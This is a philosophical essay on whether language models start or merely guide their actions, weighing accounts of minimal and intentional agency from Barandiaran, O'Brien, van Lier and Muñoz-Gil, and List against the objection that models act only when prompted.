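A language model computes nothing without input, and when it answers a question, the question sets it off. That suggests it cannot start actions. But the same model starts many actions when it has tools, and it may keep that ability without them, just as a pianist keeps her ability to play when she is away from a piano. People also disagree about whether the model guides its answers. It writes an answer a piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the text it continues, so it can retract a mistake halfway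 through. Doubters point out that it often continues from its own mistake without correcting it.

On the long task, the model clearly corrects its course, because when it runs the software and the totals are still wrong, it tries something else. It also opens files that the employee never mentioned. This shows that the model can start processes only if opening a file counts as a process of its own, rather than as a stage in the repair that the employee started. The same problem arose with the driver steering the rolling car.

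Whether the model activated by a timer starts its own actions depends on whether the timer counts as part of the system. If it does, the system starts its nightly check in the same way that the clock starts ringing. If the timer belongs to the surroundings, it prompts the model much as the employee did. The same events happen either way, so a verdict based on this test would reflect a choice about how to describe the equipment. Some researchers who study simple organisms think that a real agent determines its own boundary.

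### Minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, look for a definition of an agent that a bacterium could meet. They begin with earlier definitions from robotics and AI. One, by Smithers, requires agents to be able to "initiate, sustain, and maintain" an interaction with their environment. Another, from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, requires only that we can view a thing as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, so a thermostat would qualify. Barandiaran and his colleagues object that words such as "action" and "perceiving" need explaining as much as "agent" does.

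They propose three conditions. The first, *individuality*, is that a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does this by continually producing its own parts, including the membrane around it. What counts as part of a clock, by contrast, depends on what an observer uses it for. The second, *normativity*, is that the system must act according to its own goals or norms, so that it can succeed or fail by them. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not actions because they serve no norm of hers.

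Their remaining condition, *interactional asymmetry*, is that the system must be the active source of its interaction with its surroundings. This sounds like a requirement that an agent start its own actions. One explanation they consider is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but this doesn't fit a gliding bird, which lets the wind carry it and moves its wings only slightly. They also consider a statistical measure, on which changes in the agent regularly come before changes in its surroundings. This fails to distinguish a man who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because the physical difference between them lasts only a split second.

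They settle on the idea that an agent *modulates* the interaction, and they express it in three equations, which can be written like this:

dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

Δp = H(S), during a period T, where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its surroundings. In the first two equations, the change in each depends on both, so neither has a special role. The third equation adds the asymmetry, because the agent's own state can change some of the conditions under which the two interact. While the diver stands on the cliff, the ground holds him up. When he pushes off with his legs, he removes that condition, and gravity pulls him down. His surroundings can change such conditions too, for instance if the edge crumbles, but typically they do not.

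Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent be able to modulate the interaction at certain times. In extreme cases, it need only be able to halt the interaction. The diver meets this condition by starting his dive, after which he has little control. The gliding bird meets it by guiding its flight, though it never started the wind. The pushed skier would meet it as soon as she leaned to one side. Since starting is just one way of meeting the condition, it is closer to guidance than to initiation, and it does not support the view that an agent must have started what it is doing.

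Allowing for the extreme case creates a problem, though. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a kitten is not an agent when its mother warms it, because she is driving the interaction. But a kitten that could wriggle away could stop the warming. Guidance theories faced the same difficulty with the physiotherapist's patient. Perhaps the kitten has to *use* its ability to count as an agent, but then Frankfurt's coasting driver would not be an agent with respect to his rolling car.

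In Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition, an agent is a network of processes that keep one another going, and it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in ways that help maintain that network. A thermostat might meet the asymmetry condition, since it switches the heating on and off, but it does not keep itself in existence by warming the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the definition to require a metabolism and concludes that artificial systems lack even minimal agency. But Barandiaran and colleagues allow for other self-sustaining networks, such as habits, and say that agency need not be restricted to living things.

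A bacterium can be an agent of this minimal kind without doing anything intentionally, so the definition does not conflict with Setiya's demanding account of acting for a reason. It also cannot show that guidance is enough for *intentional* action.

### What an intentional agent would have to add

In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) asks what separates intentional agents from simpler creatures. She imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly to some nectar despite plenty of evidence that it cannot get through. Registering the nectar triggers the flight directly. If the bee also had a desire for nectar, which it could suspend when the nectar was out of reach, its behaviour would be more flexible and would have a source inside the bee.

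O'Brien doubts that even this would be enough. If biology or a designer gave the creature its desire, and information from its surroundings switches that desire on and off, the creature seems to be only a "site" of causal processes. So she suggests that an intentional agent needs some independence from the desires it was given. But it is hard to say what kind of independence would help. In her example, a computer has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it, and a 20 per cent chance of being guided by it. The designer no longer determines the outcome, but it isn't clear that the computer controls it either.

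This argument concerns where an agent's goals come from, not what started a particular movement. O'Brien says that an intentional agent's mental states help to "generate and guide" its behaviour, but she never considers a creature whose states only guide its behaviour. Her computer would be equally puzzling whether it had started itself moving or someone else had.

Her example also shows why adding randomness to a language model would not make it more of an agent. These models already generate each word partly at random. An occasional surprising word makes a model harder to predict, but that doesn't mean the model intended it.

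### How writers on AI argue

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions for minimal agency to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. They argue that a model fails the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running. It is even hard to say whether the system would be the input text, the mathematical operations on that text, or the hardware that carries them out. They argue that the model also fails the normativity condition because engineers chose the error measure used to train it, and because nothing is at stake for the model if it gets an answer wrong.

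Of Barandiaran and Almendros's arguments, only the one about asymmetry has much to do with initiation. They describe a model as "pushed by an initial prompt" (the text someone gives it to respond to) and then rolling down a path to its next output. The description fits the skier in her first few metres. But they allow that a model partly escapes this situation when engineers add memory, planning, tools and ways of checking its work. In their image, the model then rewrites the landscape it is rolling through, so they say that models fail the asymmetry condition only partially. On their account, a system that something else set going can therefore gain control of its course, and their verdict depends mainly on the other two conditions.

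Those conditions are open to challenge. A woman who needs a ventilator to breathe depends on other people and their machines to stay alive, yet she can deliberately write a letter by moving her eyes. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that her habits and projects sustain one another even if her body cannot keep itself alive, since they think a person's agency rests partly on such a network. But this reply makes it less obvious that an artificial system could never be an agent. If a system kept up commitments over several years, and each helped to preserve the others, its dependence on engineers for electricity would not be enough to exclude it.

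Barandiaran and Almendros also say that models do not notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. This is less convincing on a long task, where an error message from the billing software can lead the model to revise its work without the employee's involvement. Even if the error message counts as another prompt, people also discover many of their mistakes by seeing that something has gone wrong. Their better argument is that the model has no concern of its own for getting the result right.

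A bare language model has been compared to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains his agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. If notes can restore his agency, then a lack of internal memory is not a deep obstacle to agency for a machine that can also keep notes. However, the man had a goal of his own before he wrote it down, and the model may lack such a goal.

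van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold that does not require an agent to be alive or conscious. Three factors must influence what an agent does: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways in which it can act, and its surroundings. Its actions must change these factors in turn. An agent must also be able to develop goals beyond those it began with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack open other objects too.

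On this model, a bacterium falls below the threshold, because van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that single-celled organisms respond to things like light in ways typical of their species rather than ways learned individually. They and Barandiaran disagree about whether the bacterium is an agent, but not about whether it starts its movements.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply their model to two systems. One is Coscientist, in which a language model plans chemical experiments and carries them out with laboratory equipment. It needs a person's request to start, but they do not count this against it. They object that it has a fixed set of tools and keeps nothing from one experiment to the next. The other is a simulated town in which language models control the residents. One resident, on instructions from the researchers, organises a Valentine's Day party and invites nine others, and three of those invite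 more. The guests who accept change their plans for the day and remember the party afterwards. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say one could call these characters genuine agents within the simulation, though not yet in the open world.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the residents might be agents even though an outside instruction prompted the party. So unlike the usual initiation requirement, their threshold requires a new goal to originate in the system, rather than the movement.

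It is less clear how new the goal must be. A model repairing software may adopt the goal of writing a test for the part that keeps failing, although nobody asked for one. If this goal disappears when the repair is finished, it is less like the monkey's new interest in cracking things open. If the model keeps notes and writes such tests on later jobs because they helped before, the only thing van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could still find missing seems to be a wider range of things it can learn to do. They thought systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper came out.

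List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is more willing to call current systems agents. He argues that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities, and controls what it does. For each condition, we should ask whether our best explanations of the system's behaviour need to assume that the system meets it. We cannot easily explain why a person voted as she did by listing the states of her brain cells, and similarly we may understand a complicated AI system better through its goals and its picture of the world than through its algorithm.

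List argues that a deterministic program can have alternatives. A description of the program's goals and beliefs leaves out most of the detail about what is happening in its circuits, so it may allow several next steps even when the full detail allows only one. He thinks the coarser description is the relevant one for choice.

List's account of control consists of two claims about what would happen in other circumstances. Suppose a man raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would not have raised it, and with the intention he would also have raised it in similar circumstances. The intention therefore makes the difference to whether he raises his arm, and List does not require it to have started the movement. If the skier turns left because she means to avoid a tree, her intention makes the difference to the turn no matter who pushed her.

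But List's two claims can both be true when there is no control. For example, they are true of a nervous climber who trembles and drops the rope whenever he wants to be rid of his partner. List suggests that his conditions may need fine-tuning, and requiring guidance would be a natural addition. As they stand, the conditions do not help us choose between initiation and guidance.

List's more immediate problem is whether language models have beliefs and desires at all. He mentions the objection that a model may give different people inconsistent answers, which suggests that it has no stable belief behind them. He responds by citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that having beliefs may help a model predict text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that encode places and dates. This is evidence that models represent the world, but it is weaker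 evidence about whether they want anything.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) looks for evidence of wants in systems like the residents of the simulated town, which choose what to do by observing, reflecting and planning. It argues that their design resembles our everyday picture of how people's minds work. The resemblance is real, but someone wrote "loves to help people" into one resident's description, and critics will say that this phrase only describes a desire. A defender may answer that the phrase functions as a desire if it steadily shapes what the character plans and does. Neither side needs to settle whether the character starts its own actions.

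### "It only acts when prompted"

An action can be intentional even when someone else requests it. A pharmacist may spend her whole day filling prescriptions that customers hand her, and she fills every one intentionally. Aristotle likewise allowed that an animal's surroundings may prompt it to move. People often deny that language models are agents because the models act only when someone prompts them, but this counts against the models only if a prompt differs from a request in some way that matters.

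If an engineer set a timer to run a model every midnight without a prompt, that alone should not persuade anyone who doubted that the model was an agent. The outside prompt therefore cannot be the only reason for doubt. Someone who thinks that agents must start their own actions can reply that a timer is the wrong sort of start, since the model itself has to start things for some purpose of its own. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the model's purpose more important than the absence of a prompt.

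Long periods of inactivity do not prevent a being from acting when it is awake. This bears on whether it matters that nothing goes on in the model between prompts, whereas the pharmacist has a life between customers. Suppose a woman has an illness that makes her fall into a dreamless sleep whenever she finishes a task, and she wakes only when someone taps her on the shoulder. She would depend on other people for every period of activity, but if somebody woke her and asked her to bake a loaf, she would bake it intentionally. Once awake, she could also decide to write to her sister instead, so she would pass even the test of being able to start something.

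This suggests looking at what a model does when its instructions let it choose. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models open-ended autonomy. In all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the models set themselves projects, such as producing something or researching a subject. In all three runs with Anthropic's Opus, the model turned to philosophical questions. The prompt evidently did not determine which task a model would take up, since different models chose different tasks. The paper attributes the models' consistency across runs to tendencies acquired in training.

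That is some evidence that a model can start things in the weak sense, but it isn't strong evidence for anything more, because the researchers still had to set the models running and there were only nine runs. The role of training doesn't prove that the models can't start their own actions. A man raised in a family of carpenters may start making a table whenever he has a free afternoon, and he still chooses to make it even though his upbringing explains why he does.

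Another suggested difference is that people can refuse requests. Models refuse some requests too, although they have to produce some output when prompted. Similarly, the pharmacist can't avoid hearing her customer, but she can choose how to respond, and she will refuse a prescription that looks forged because she cares about her patients and her licence. Some will say that a model isn't exercising any judgement of its own if it refuses only because its training made refusal likely for that type of request, but they then need to explain how the pharmacist's training differs.

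The best argument for a difference between requests and prompts is that a request normally appeals to goals a person already has, whereas a prompt can supply the goals. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) distinguishes a plain request to a language model from an *instantiating prompt*, which describes the agent the model should be, including its objectives. If a customer could make someone a pharmacist who wanted to cure people just by telling her she was one, we would wonder whose purposes she was serving. An instantiating prompt seems closer to the device in the previous section that gave a woman the intention to pick up a cup.

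It mattered a great deal whether that woman could give up the intention afterwards, and the same question applies to the model that receives its objectives in a prompt. If it keeps pursuing its objective whatever it discovers, the prompt controls it much as the setting controls the thermostat. If it drops the objective on finding that the repair would wipe out customers' records, something else in the model is affecting what it does. A critic who objects that this also came from outside, through training, needs a further argument, because people did not choose their earliest desires either.

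The objection from prompting therefore contains two complaints. The first is that someone else set the model going. This is about who starts the action, and it is a weak complaint because it applies to the pharmacist too. The second is that the model's goals are only borrowed. This is about what makes guidance an agent's own, and it would remain even if nobody ever prompted the model again.

If a model can complete long tasks without help, that is good evidence that it guides its actions, but it does not show that the model has goals of its own. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. Suppose a model can complete, about half the time, tasks that would take such a person two working days. The model itself may run for more or less time than that, but it could not finish a task of that size without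 keeping track of a goal and correcting mistakes along the way.

The length or difficulty of a task that a model completed would not be evidence about whose goal it was pursuing. An autopilot can hold an aircraft on course across an ocean, but the pilot enters the destination. A child who spends two minutes building a tower of bricks because she feels like it is pursuing her own goal, though her task is much shorter and easier.
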